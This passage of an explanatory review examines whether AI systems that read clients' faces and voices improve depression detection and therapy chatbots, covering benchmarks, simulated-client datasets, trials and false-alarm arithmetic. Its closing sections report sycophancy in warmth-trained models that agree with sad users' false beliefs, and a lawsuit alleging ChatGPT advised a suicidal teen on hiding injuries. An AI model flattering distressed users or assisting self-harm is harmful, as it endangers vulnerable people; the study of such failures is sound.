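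Chen and colleagues then used the models' ratings to study how clients respond to their therapists. When a therapist's response was more empathic, clients expressed slightly more sadness, anxiety, fear and depression in their next turn. The study can't show that empathy caused the increase. But if empathy helps clients voice painful feelings, a tool that treated every increase in sadness as a warning would sometimes flag good therapy.

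### Estimating depression from interviews

Researchers have also tried for years to estimate how depressed someone is from a recorded interview. Depression lasts for weeks, so this isn't the same as reading an emotion, but it directly tests how much seeing someone's face improves an estimate based on their words alone.

Most recent studies use a collection called E-DAIC, in which 275 American adults, some of them veterans, talk to an on-screen interviewer for about 20 minutes. Each participant filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 24, and 10 is the usual cut-off for a positive screen. The participants weren't selected from people in treatment, so most had few symptoms.

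In *Harnessing multimodal approaches for depression detection using large language models*, an early attempt with a general language model, Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 summarise what each transcript suggested about depression. They then trained a second model to turn these summaries into a PHQ-8 score. They also tried adding facial measurements, but the most accurate version used only the transcript and a check on the quality of the speech. Its average error was 2.85 points.

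The newest system, described by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, uses words, voice and face together. It isn't a conversational model either. The researchers trained versions with different inputs and tested them on 56 people. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which lowers the score when predictions are too high, too low or too bunched together:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2 \times \text{covariance of predicted and actual scores}}{\text{variance of predicted} + \text{variance of actual} + (\text{difference in means})^2}$$

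As with weighted kappa, a perfect system scores 1 and one that gives everyone the same score gets 0.

| Input | CCC | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Words | .746 | 3.36 |
| Voice | .002 | 5.38 |
| Face | .016 | 5.39 |
| Words and voice | .766 | 3.31 |
| Words and face | .763 | 3.31 |
| All three | .762 | 3.30 |

Adding the face and voice to the words raised agreement by .016, less than the usual difference between two training runs of the words-only version. When the researchers swapped in another person's face, only 5% of the full system's predictions changed. Swapping the voice changed none, while swapping the words changed more than 80%.

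#### Why the face added so little

Earlier studies of this collection had reported some success with the face or voice alone, and Tang and colleagues found a likely reason for part of that success. Interviews differ in length, so software pads the shorter ones with zeros. Unless the programmer prevents it, a model can infer each interview's length from the padding. Length alone predicts depression slightly (a CCC of .141). When the researchers let their face-only and voice-only models use the padding, the scores rose from near zero to about .2.

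But their result doesn't prove that faces contain no useful information. The system received facial and vocal measurements averaged over each thing the person said, which would hide a brief smile or a break in the voice. It was also trained on data from only 163 people, and the combined versions started from a model already trained on words. The Trier researchers, who used much more detailed measurements and longer recordings, did get better results by including the face.

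More importantly, neither SIGMA nor the Trier system is the kind of multimodal language model that a therapist might use today, and the language model in Sadeghi and colleagues' study had only the transcript. These results show what older methods can extract from patients' faces and voices. A current model given the recordings directly might do better or worse.

#### How far to trust the scores

Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, tested how reliable results on these collections are. They trained 96 versions of a depression classifier and ranked them twice, once on the official 56-person test set and once in repeated tests on the other participants. The version that came first in the repeated tests came 20th on the official set, and the version that came first on the official set came 41st in the repeated tests. Small differences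 on the official set are therefore very weak evidence that one system is better than another. Tang and colleagues present SIGMA as the most accurate system, but they compare it with the version of Sadeghi and colleagues' system that included the face, not with the version that had an error of 2.85.

This also limits what a newer system can show. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Summary Generation for Interpretable Multimodal Depression Detection*, use summaries written by a language model to guide how their system combines words, voice and face. They report clear improvements on E-DAIC and on a Chinese collection, CMDC. An improvement in the whole system doesn't reveal how much the face contributed, and success on CMDC may not carry over to other patients. When Ishikawa and Duke took an existing text classifier that scored about .95 on CMDC and tried it on two other Chinese collections,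 its scores fell to between .13 and .45. (Their measure was F1, or its average over depressed and non-depressed people.)

A general language model did fairly well without any training on the interviews. Ishikawa and Duke gave transcripts to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and asked it to estimate the participants' PHQ-8 answers. It would rate a depressed participant higher than a non-depressed one about 82% of the time. At the cut-off they used, it identified 58 of the 86 depressed participants but also flagged 51 of the 189 others, so nearly half of the people it flagged were not depressed. Adding voice and face data to the researchers' own trained system did not consistently improve its results.

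They also examined what the text models respond to by dividing each person's interview into stretches with a lot of talk about symptoms and stretches with little. A text model's estimated probability of depression was .42 higher for the stretches about symptoms, while an audio model's estimate hardly changed. The text model seems to rely largely on people saying that they sleep badly or feel hopeless. This is legitimate evidence that a clinician would use too, but a questionnaire already collects it.

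SIGMA tends to overestimate symptoms in people who have few and underestimate them in people who have many. At the usual cut-off, it missed 10 of the 21 people who screened positive, including three with scores between 16 and 19.

### Why patients may be harder to read

Most emotion models learn from actors or from ordinary people on the internet, and patients may show emotion differently. *Digital Phenotyping for Differential Diagnosis of Major Depressive Episode*, a 2023 review, describes studies in which people with more severe depression smiled less, moved their heads less and showed more contempt. The review takes this as a sign of social withdrawal, since they make fewer expressions that invite others closer and more that keep them away. Most general models failed to recognise contempt in photographs, so a model could easily miss this pattern.

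General models tend to label faint expressions "neutral." Patients with reduced facial expression may show only faint expressions even when their feelings are strong, so a model could label them "neutral" for an entire session.

Altered facial expression is common enough in schizophrenia that researchers have tried to measure it automatically. In *Dimensional Information-Theoretic Measurement of Facial Emotion Expressions in Schizophrenia*, Hamm, Pinkham and colleagues (2014) developed measures of how ambiguous and how distinctive a person's expressions are, and applied them to 28 people with schizophrenia and 26 without. A classifier that must choose one emotion hides this ambiguity, because it gives a definite label whether the expression is clear or ambiguous.

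The Trier face study excluded patients whose main diagnosis was schizophrenia, because the researchers expected their emotions to be hard to rate. It also excluded people with paralysis, burns or other physical conditions that limit expression. Its correlations of .37 and .44 therefore come from patients who were probably easier to read than those in many psychiatric clinics.

Models may well be less accurate with other groups of patients. Some antipsychotic drugs can stiffen the face. Autistic people may express emotion in ways that non-autistic observers misread, and a model trained on those observers' labels would probably repeat their mistakes. Emotional numbing, a recognised symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), might look like calm to a therapist. It is unclear how much any of these lowers a model's accuracy. Only seven patients (about 8%) in Hallmen and colleagues' study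 had PTSD as their main diagnosis. Terhürne and colleagues couldn't compare diagnoses in their sample, and Chen and colleagues had only one or two clients for each condition.

#### Patients who hide what they feel

Some patients conceal their distress on purpose. The 2023 review notes, for example, that people may under-report symptoms of depression because of stigma. It argues that nonverbal behaviour is mostly outside conscious control and so could reveal what patients don't say. This is the strongest reason to give a model a camera and a microphone, since a system that relies on patients describing their symptoms will do worst with those who avoid doing so.

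The interview studies don't support this hope, because the face and voice contributed almost nothing there. But they couldn't have supported it much even if it were justified, because they score models against the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that participants fill in themselves. If a man hides his depression on the questionnaire too, a model that detected it from his face would be marked wrong. The symptom questionnaires in Trier have the same limitation.

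A fair test would need evidence that doesn't depend on what the patient chose to reveal at the time. Researchers could use later events, such as a hospital admission, or ask patients after treatment in which sessions they had hidden something.

### Patients compared with other people

A direct comparison requires the same model to judge patients and non-patients under the same conditions. Akiyama, Matsumoto and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Subjective Facial Emotion Recognition*, did this with 31 people with schizophrenia and 40 healthy people in Japan. Each participant talked for about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot that an operator controlled from another room. A nurse then chose one clip of five to ten seconds from each conversation in which the person's expression changed. Two nurses, a psychiatrist and a specialist face classifier labelled the clips, without sound,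 as one of six emotions or "neutral".

The classifier agreed with all three clinicians on 3 of the 31 patients (10%) and 6 of the 40 healthy participants (15%). The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .72). Agreement with the individual clinicians didn't favour either group consistently:

| Clinician | Patients | Healthy participants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 43% |
| B | 34% | 53% |
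| C | 25% | 18% |

This doesn't show that the classifier reads patients as well as it reads other people. With such small groups, even a large difference could go undetected. Agreement was also so low for the healthy participants that it couldn't have been much lower for patients. It was low partly because the classifier can't match all three clinicians when they disagree with each other.

The choice of clips and participants probably made the patients look easier to read than usual. The nurse would have had nothing to select from a person whose face never changed. The researchers also excluded people in the residual stage of schizophrenia, when flattened expression is often most noticeable. The patients who took part were on stable doses of medication, so any difference between the groups could have come from the drugs rather than the illness.

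## Whether seeing or hearing the client improves an AI's responses

Some developers want an AI to talk with clients without a therapist in between. For such a system, reading emotion is useful only if it leads to better replies. Two studies by researchers at POSTECH, a South Korean university, tested whether showing a model the client's face improved its replies. In both, other language models played the clients.

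### One photograph per client

*Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces M2CoSC, a dataset of 429 short conversations using cognitive reframing, the part of CBT in which a client learns to question a distorted thought. GPT-4 wrote the client's lines, and a version of GPT-4 that accepts images wrote the therapist's.

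For each conversation, the researchers randomly paired a negative thought from an existing collection with a photograph from AffectNet. They told GPT-4 which expression the photograph showed so that it could write a client who matched it. Three English speakers then checked the conversations, and the researchers deleted any in which the face clearly didn't fit the words.

They fine-tuned two small models on 329 of the conversations: LLaVA, which accepts images, and LLaMA2, which accepts only text. They also tried a "multi-hop" version of the fine-tuned LLaVA, which identifies the client's expression, thought and thinking error in separate steps and uses them in its replies. GPT-3.5 played 100 clients, and GPT-4 scored the resulting conversations from 0 to 3:

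| Model | Receives the face | Empathy | Guidance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | No | 2.67 | 1.60 | 1.54 |
| LLaMA2, fine-tuned | No | 2.69 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| LLaVA | Yes | 2.64 | 1.79 | 1.74 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | Yes | 2.92 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned, multi-hop | Yes | 2.98 | 2.51 | 2.49 |

Two psychotherapists also compared single replies to the same conversations. On average, they preferred the multi-hop model to the fine-tuned text model 81% of the time, and to the fine-tuned LLaVA without the extra steps 59% of the time.

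The scores don't fit very well with Kim and colleagues' explanation that seeing the face gave LLaVA its advantage over the text model, LLaMA2. After both models were fine-tuned, LLaVA's biggest lead was in guidance (practical advice). Its lead in empathy, where a face should help most, was much smaller, although empathy scores were already near the maximum. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA also received the face but was no more empathic than LLaMA2. In a separate test of opening replies, it scored 0.64 for empathy, compared with 1.58 for LLaMA2.

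It is also strange that fine-tuning barely changed LLaMA2, since the conversations contain plenty of good advice in text. The researchers attribute this to LLaMA2 not seeing the client's face, but the two models also differ in other ways, and the training may have worked better on LLaVA. Testing the fine-tuned LLaVA with a blank image, or with another client's face as Tang and colleagues did for depression, would have isolated the effect of the face.

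The judges couldn't check whether a reply suited the client's face. The therapists received only the conversation and the two replies, and the version of GPT-4 that gave the scores accepts only text. A reply such as "I can see how upset you are" would sound empathic to the judges even if the client in the photograph looked bored.

### A new face for each statement

The same group's second dataset, Mirror, is about clients who resist therapy, for instance by dismissing a suggestion or half-agreeing with it. *MIRROR* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that text-based models miss this resistance because clients often express it with a look or a sigh.

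Mirror has 3,073 conversations, with a picture of the client for nearly every statement. GPT-4o-mini wrote each session as a screenplay with stage directions, such as "slightly defensive, arms crossed". A second model turned each statement and its stage directions into a description of a facial expression. An image generator then drew that expression on a face based on a celebrity photograph. According to the screenplay instructions, when a client says "I'm fine" while frowning, the therapist should gently mention the mismatch and ask whether something else is on the client's mind.

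The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on these conversations. Their best version, Mirror, plans the session in advance and describes the client's expression in words before each reply. They tested it on 600 new resistant clients played by GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o rated the emotional bond between client and therapist from 1 to 5. Mirror scored 3.48, compared with 3.36 for Llama-3-8B, a general text model, and 3.15 for Camel, a text model trained for CBT.

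Two people with counselling qualifications also compared the models on 200 cases. Depending on the question, they preferred the Mirror model to Camel in 56% to 58% of comparisons and to Llama-3-8B in 60% to 66%, where 50% would mean no preference.

The human judgements matter more here because GPT-4o was an unreliable judge. It rated Llama-3-8B above Camel on all three measures of the working relationship, while the human experts preferred Camel on two of them and were evenly split on the third.

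Kim and colleagues also compared each model's scores with resistant and cooperative clients. They conclude that models with vision cope better with resistance. These are the changes in the bond score when the client resists:

| Model | Receives the face | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | −0.25 |
| Camel | No | −0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | −0.14 |
| LLaVA | Yes | −0.16 |
| LLaVA trained on Mirror | Yes | −0.09 |
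| Best Mirror version | Yes | −0.02 |

LLaVA without the Mirror training received the same kind of pictures and did slightly worse than Llama-3-8B, which received none. The simplest explanation is that the Mirror models did better because they had trained on thousands of conversations with resistant clients, while Camel's training didn't focus on such clients.

One comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of reading the client's face. Adding a written description of the client's expression to the version that already planned its sessions raised the bond score by 0.03 points, raised collaboration by 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and slightly lowered interpersonal effectiveness. Both versions received the pictures, so this comparison measures the benefit of describing the expression in words, which seems to be small.

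Responding to resistance also takes more than noticing it. *ODRA* (2026), which describes another method for generating therapy conversations, criticises a Mirror dialogue in which the therapist overuses reframing. The client finally objects, "I just don't see how that reframing helps."

### Faces that match the script

Mirror hides the script's stage directions from the AI therapist but uses them to create pictures of the client's face, and software discards pictures that match the directions poorly. A model that receives the pictures therefore gets a version of the script's notes on how the client feels, while a text-only model does not. If the model with pictures did better, that would show that knowing the client's emotional state helps, but a real client's face is a much less reliable guide to that state.

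A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Fine-tuned LLaVA scored 0.23 points higher for empathy than fine-tuned LLaMA2 on M2CoSC. Suppose that the whole difference came from the face, and that a real face helped only in the 23% of emotional episodes in which Durán and Fernández-Dols found at least part of the predicted expression. The gain would then be

$$0.23 \times 0.23 \approx 0.05$$

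on a three-point scale. This ignores any replies that a misread face makes worse. Other expressions could also help in the remaining episodes, so the figure is only an illustration.

The Mirror researchers did try their model on videos of real people, from a collection of counselling demonstrations. They show its replies to four resistant clients, including one who keeps answering "I don't know" and one who thinks everyone drinks as much as he does. The replies acknowledge the clients' feelings and ask open questions, as a counsellor might. But the researchers didn't score the replies or compare them with a text-only model's, and the two clients described here make their resistance clear in words.

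### Trials of chatbots that only read text

The best-known trial of a text-only therapy chatbot suggests that a chatbot can help clients without seeing or hearing them. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a text chatbot from Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list.

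The 106 people who used Therabot improved more than those on the waiting list in all three groups. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, a paper on a different chatbot, gives effect sizes of 0.627 to 0.903 for the trial. An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the usual spread of scores, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a mental health professional.

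But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. People on it know they are getting nothing, while Therabot users get attention, daily prompts and a reason to expect improvement. The trial doesn't show whether Therabot works as well as a human therapist, or whether it would work better if it could hear the client.

In a later trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot app, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. Depression scores on the main questionnaire fell more with the app (effect size 0.47) and with ChatGPT (0.44) than with no treatment. A second depression questionnaire and the measures of anxiety and well-being showed no significant benefit, and the app didn't significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

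Participants could type or speak to either chatbot, so the study didn't test text alone. The results suggest that much of the short-term benefit comes from having something to talk to about one's problems. If a system designed for therapy helps little more than a general chatbot, a camera may not add much either, although groups of about 50 people are too small to detect a modest difference.

Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot didn't reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a full year. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a broader review of trials, which found that depressive symptoms fell modestly but that the trials were too weak to show that the AI itself was responsible. These results leave plenty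 of room for improvement, but they don't show whether better perception of emotion would help.

### Strong empathy, weak adaptation

Scores for therapists' skills give a better idea of what text chatbots lack. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot's skill in single CBT sessions with 65 young adults to results from 18 earlier studies of human therapists. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. The participants were university students with problems such as perfectionism or anxiety about giving presentations. Each exchanged about 49 messages with the chatbot in 30 minutes. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which runs from 0 to 66 and treats 40 as competent.

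The chatbot averaged 38.1 after adjustment and reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Human therapists averaged 40.3. The difference was statistically significant overall (effect size −0.30), but not when the comparison included only the six best studies (−0.08). The chatbot scored higher than the therapists in the five medium-quality studies (0.52). The overall deficit must therefore come from the weakest studies, in which the therapists had the highest scores.

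Dolan reports that the chatbot scored higher than human therapists on general skills such as expressing empathy and working collaboratively. It was weaker at identifying a client's key beliefs, guiding her to her own insights and adapting its techniques to her.

This pattern weakens the case for cameras, because M2CoSC and Mirror use the client's face mainly to make replies more empathic, which the text chatbot already did well. The skills it lacked depend heavily on what the client says. For example, to find out that a student's perfectionism comes from a fear of disappointing her parents, the chatbot needs to ask good questions and keep track of the answers. Her face might show which answer upset her, but the chatbot would still have to follow up on it well.

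The raters knew they were assessing an AI, and they worked from transcripts, although the scale was designed for audio or video. Warm sentences probably look better in a transcript than they feel to a client who just typed "I'm fine" while crying. The high empathy score therefore shows that the chatbot writes empathic replies, but not that it notices when someone needs one.

A small experiment by Acevedo and colleagues, reported in Psychiatric News (2025), suggests that a therapist working only by text can do much better than a weak chatbot. A psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each held a 45-minute session with a person playing a patient, and the psychiatrist used only Zoom's text chat. Of 75 mental health professionals who read the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved, 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skilful and 16% rated ChatGPT that highly. Neither could see or hear the patient,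 so the psychiatrist's advantage must have come from better use of the words. The experiment tested only one psychiatrist and a model from 2022, so it is weak evidence of the size of the gap today.

### Voice and video compared with text

The most direct test would randomly assign clients to text, voice or video sessions with the same AI therapist. No such trial seems to have been published. Several studies come close, but each lacks an essential part of this design.

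*The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a review, found that text chatbots did worse than other formats. For example, a text chatbot reduced stress with an effect size of 0.36, compared with 0.52 for a virtual human. But these studies varied what the user sees and hears. An animated face may make a program more engaging even if the program receives no information about the user's expression.

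Many voice chatbots don't detect tone. *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth* reviewed 39 studies. Every system accepted text, and only two also accepted speech. The review describes voice chatbots as text chatbots with speech recognition added, so they respond only to the words. Some clients may still find speaking easier than typing, but a trial of such a system would not test emotion recognition from tone.

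The closest comparison of speech and text in the same model uses simulated clients. Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella (2026), in *MyMentorLLM*, had Google's Gemma 4 models play both the patient and a trainee therapist. In one condition, the models exchanged text. In the other, software read each reply aloud and the other model received the recording. The same model then acted as supervisor and scored the transcript on the 66-point scale:

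| Model | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 52.7 | 56.0 |

With 300 sessions in each condition, these differences are too large to be chance. But they don't show that hearing a real client makes a model worse. Text-to-speech software produced the patient's voice, so it may have contained almost no emotional information beyond the words, and the model also had to understand speech. The supervisor read only the transcript, and so couldn't reward a trainee for responding to a trembling voice.

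A third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, processed and produced speech directly. It scored 30.0, close to the average of 31.0 for human clinicians learning CBT in an earlier study. Rizzi and colleagues suggest that live speech may expose weaknesses that polished text conceals. They acknowledge that this condition used a different model and a different supervisor, either of which could explain the lower score.

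*Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) followed users of Clare, a mental health agent that offers both voice and text, but it doesn't settle the question either. The study was observational, and users who choose to speak may differ from those who choose to type, so even a large difference between the two groups wouldn't show that the voice itself helped.

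### The people the trials leave out

The trials are fairly good evidence that text is enough for some people. Participants in the Therabot trial had serious problems and improved without the chatbot seeing or hearing them. Talking to a machine may even reduce the need to detect hidden feelings. Kuta and colleagues cite evidence that people who believe they are talking to a computer are more willing to open up and express sadness than people who believe a human is operating it.

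The main objection is that these studies exclude many of the people for whom nonverbal signs matter most. Herbener and colleagues left out students with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder, and Kuta and colleagues left out anyone in psychiatric treatment. Heinz and colleagues included people with clinical problems, but recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms and screened them before the trial. People who hide their symptoms on a screening questionnaire may not qualify for such a trial, and those who can't describe their feelings are unlikely to volunteer to type about them every day.

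Average results can also hide failures. A chatbot could help most of its users yet miss every time a client's words didn't match their feelings.

This objection is a good reason not to generalise from the trials to all clients, but it isn't evidence that a camera or microphone would help the people the trials excluded. A model may not be able to read patients with flattened expressions, and being able to detect distress rarely changed how the voice systems handled the simulated emergency calls. For a client who says "I'm fine" but isn't, a text chatbot that asks a follow-up question might do as well as a system with a camera, and it would be much easier to test.

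## What a misreading costs a distressed person

A misreading does no harm until someone acts on it. If a system takes a client's flat "I'm fine" at face value, the harm depends on what the therapist or chatbot says next and how the client reacts. No study seems to have followed a model's misreading through all of those steps, so the harm has to be partly inferred from experiments on being misunderstood, studies of human therapists, and medical records.

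### Missed distress

A therapist or chatbot that misses a client's distress will most likely carry on as planned. For example, the therapist may start the next exercise, or the chatbot may congratulate the client on a good week.

Psychologists call a response invalidating if it tells someone that she is wrong about her own experience. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) reviews several experiments on this. In one, students given invalidating feedback during a stressful maths task felt worse and their heart rates rose, while the heart rates of students given validating feedback fell. In another, invalidating feedback raised heart rate compared with neutral feedback, but validating feedback was no better than neutral. So a bland reply may do less harm than one that contradicts the client. Overlooking a feeling is also milder than denying it, so these experiments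 probably overstate the harm of a simple miss. A chatbot that says "You sound well!" to someone who has been crying comes closer to the invalidating feedback they tested.

Missed suicide risk is much more serious. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* examined the records of people in Sweden who later died by suicide. Only 24% had any suicidal thoughts or behaviour recorded in specialised physical healthcare during their last two years. About a third saw a doctor there in their last month, but most had no suicide risk assessment. Clinicians don't ask about a problem they haven't noticed, though the records can't show how many of these people would have lived if someone had asked.

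Listening carefully to what people say would not be enough either. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies and found that only 41% of people who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts in an earlier assessment. A camera might not find all of the other 59%. Some may have been hiding such thoughts, but others may not have had any yet, since the studies that followed people over time did so for an average of nine years.

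Most people who express suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide. In those same follow-up studies, 1.7% did. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found suicidal thoughts in 76.4% of emergency referrals to a psychiatric service, but these thoughts were only very weakly associated with later suicide. Suicidal thoughts are a good reason to offer care, but even a perfect detector of them would poorly predict who will die by suicide.

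### False alarms and wrong names

A system can also label a calm client as distressed, as some face classifiers do with older people's resting faces. A therapist who believes the label may offer comfort the client doesn't need, or cut short an exposure exercise that was going well.

Some evidence suggests that the amount of sympathy matters. *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes*, a study of therapy by text message, found that outcomes tended to be better when therapists matched a client's negative sentiment, but it cautions therapists against sounding more negative than the client. A tool that exaggerates a client's sadness could lead a therapist to do that. This is an inference, because the study examined therapists' language, not software.

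If the system detects distress but mislabels it, the therapist may respond to a problem the client doesn't have. Suppose a client has gone quiet because she is angry with her therapist, and the system reports sadness. The therapist comforts her instead of asking what he did wrong. The rupture between them continues, and the client has one more reason to think he doesn't understand her.

Kuo and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the same reply can have different effects depending on the emotion it responds to. They asked 126 students to imagine being rejected and to rate their emotions. A computer then validated each student's main emotion by saying that 90% of other people had reported it too, or invalidated it by saying that only 10% had. When the computer validated shame or sadness, students who found it harder to manage their emotions had a larger rise in positive feeling, but when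 it validated fear, they had a smaller one.

In the therapy transcripts that Chen and colleagues studied, the link between a therapist's empathy and the emotions the client expressed next was about six times as strong for sadness, anxiety and similar feelings as for anger, contempt and disgust. If the link is causal, responding with sympathy to a client who is angry but was read as sad may do little to bring out the anger.

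High spirits can be misread too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT might take this for play and reinforce a dangerous belief by asking curious questions. The example involves only text, but a cheerful voice would probably make the mistake easier to make.

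### Changes over time

A system can get every reading in a session roughly right and still miss that the client is getting worse. A distress rating of 3 is normal for a client who is always at 3, but it shows a decline in a client who was at 1 last month. The counselling centre's records showed that human therapists are bad at noticing such declines, so a model that also misses them leaves the client no worse off than before. It could do harm if the therapist assumes the software is tracking changes and stops sending questionnaires.

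Developers of text chatbots face the same problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary on its own but alarming after earlier signs of distress, possibly in a different conversation. To address this, a separate model writes a short factual note about those signs, which ChatGPT uses for a limited time. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% within one long conversation and by 39% across several conversations.

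OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

### One thousand turns

How much these mistakes matter depends on how often each one happens. The error rates in the following example are illustrative and don't come from any real product.

A clinic runs a distress detector on 1,000 client turns, 50 of which show severe distress. The detector catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It therefore finds 40 distressed turns, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are right is

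$$\frac{40}{40 + 95} \approx 30\%$$

The same detector does much worse where severe distress is rarer:

| Turns with severe distress | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% | 89.5% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7.5% | 89.9% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 4 | 1 | about 1,000 | 0.4% | 90.0% |

Accuracy mostly reflects the calm turns, so it rises slightly from row to row while the alarms become nearly useless. Average recall per class is 85% in all three rows, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

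The last row is realistic for a general chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 5 in 10,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that catches 80% of these could wrongly flag only about one in 2,500 other messages if half of its alarms are to be right. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

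Whether a 30% hit rate is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. In the first row there are about 2.4 false alarms for each correct one, so acting on them makes sense if the benefit of helping one distressed client outweighs the harm of 2.4 unnecessary interventions. It easily does if the intervention is a gentle question, but this is much less clear for a call to the emergency services. In the last row the ratio is about 250 to 1, and even a gentle question would become tiresome.

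The example also measures detection by turn, but a clinic needs to notice distress in each client. Suppose the 50 distressed turns come from five clients, ten from each. If the detector's misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten turns from a given client would be 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. But a model's mistakes tend to repeat, and some clients show little on their faces whatever they feel. All ten misses could come from one such client, whose distress would never trigger an alarm even though the detector caught 80% of distressed turns overall.

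### Why the same error can weigh more on a distressed person

A client who feels well can usually dismiss a wrong guess, but someone in severe distress may be too exhausted to argue, or may accept the system's answer because she doesn't know what she feels. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Kuo and colleagues expected students who had trouble managing their emotions to react more strongly to invalidation, but did not find a significant effect. Their participants were undergraduates who imagined a rejection and then read a message for ten seconds, so the result may not hold for patients in a crisis.

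There is better evidence that some chatbots become less reliable when a user is sad. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to make them warmer while keeping their content the same. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

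The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, but anger and happiness did not change it significantly. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to endorse a false belief the user had stated, and this effect was strongest when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's main illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

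Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. This didn't cause a similar loss of accuracy, so the warmth was probably responsible, rather than retraining in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on one. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

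These models had no trouble detecting sadness, because the users stated it outright. Better perception would not have prevented the errors and might cause more. A warm model that could detect sadness in a voice might become more agreeable with people who had never mentioned being sad.

The study tested factual questions, but a depressed client's false beliefs are more likely to be about herself. If she says that her friends would be relieved never to hear from her again, a model trained to sound supportive might agree. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs of the same tendency in questions about personal advice, but they note that real messages may seldom combine a factual question with an emotional disclosure. The five models date from 2024, and companies may train newer ones differently.

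A therapist in the room could correct such a reply, but many people use chatbots alone, so nobody else sees the misreading. The psychiatrist Allen Frances says in *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy* (Webb, 2026) that even patients who have a therapist often consult chatbots between sessions without telling the therapist.

### What went wrong in deployed chatbots

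Most of the known cases involve text, so they don't show how well a model reads a face or voice. They do help distinguish systems that failed to detect distress from those that detected it and responded badly. OpenAI admitted to both problems in an August 2025 post. The classifier that blocks harmful content sometimes "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing." Even when ChatGPT detects distress and points to a suicide hotline at first, it may give an answer that breaks its own rules much later in a long conversation.

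OpenAI published the post on the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, the system also correctly recognised injuries in photographs he sent. Yet Fortune (2025) reports that after one suicide attempt, the chatbot advised him on how to cover the marks.

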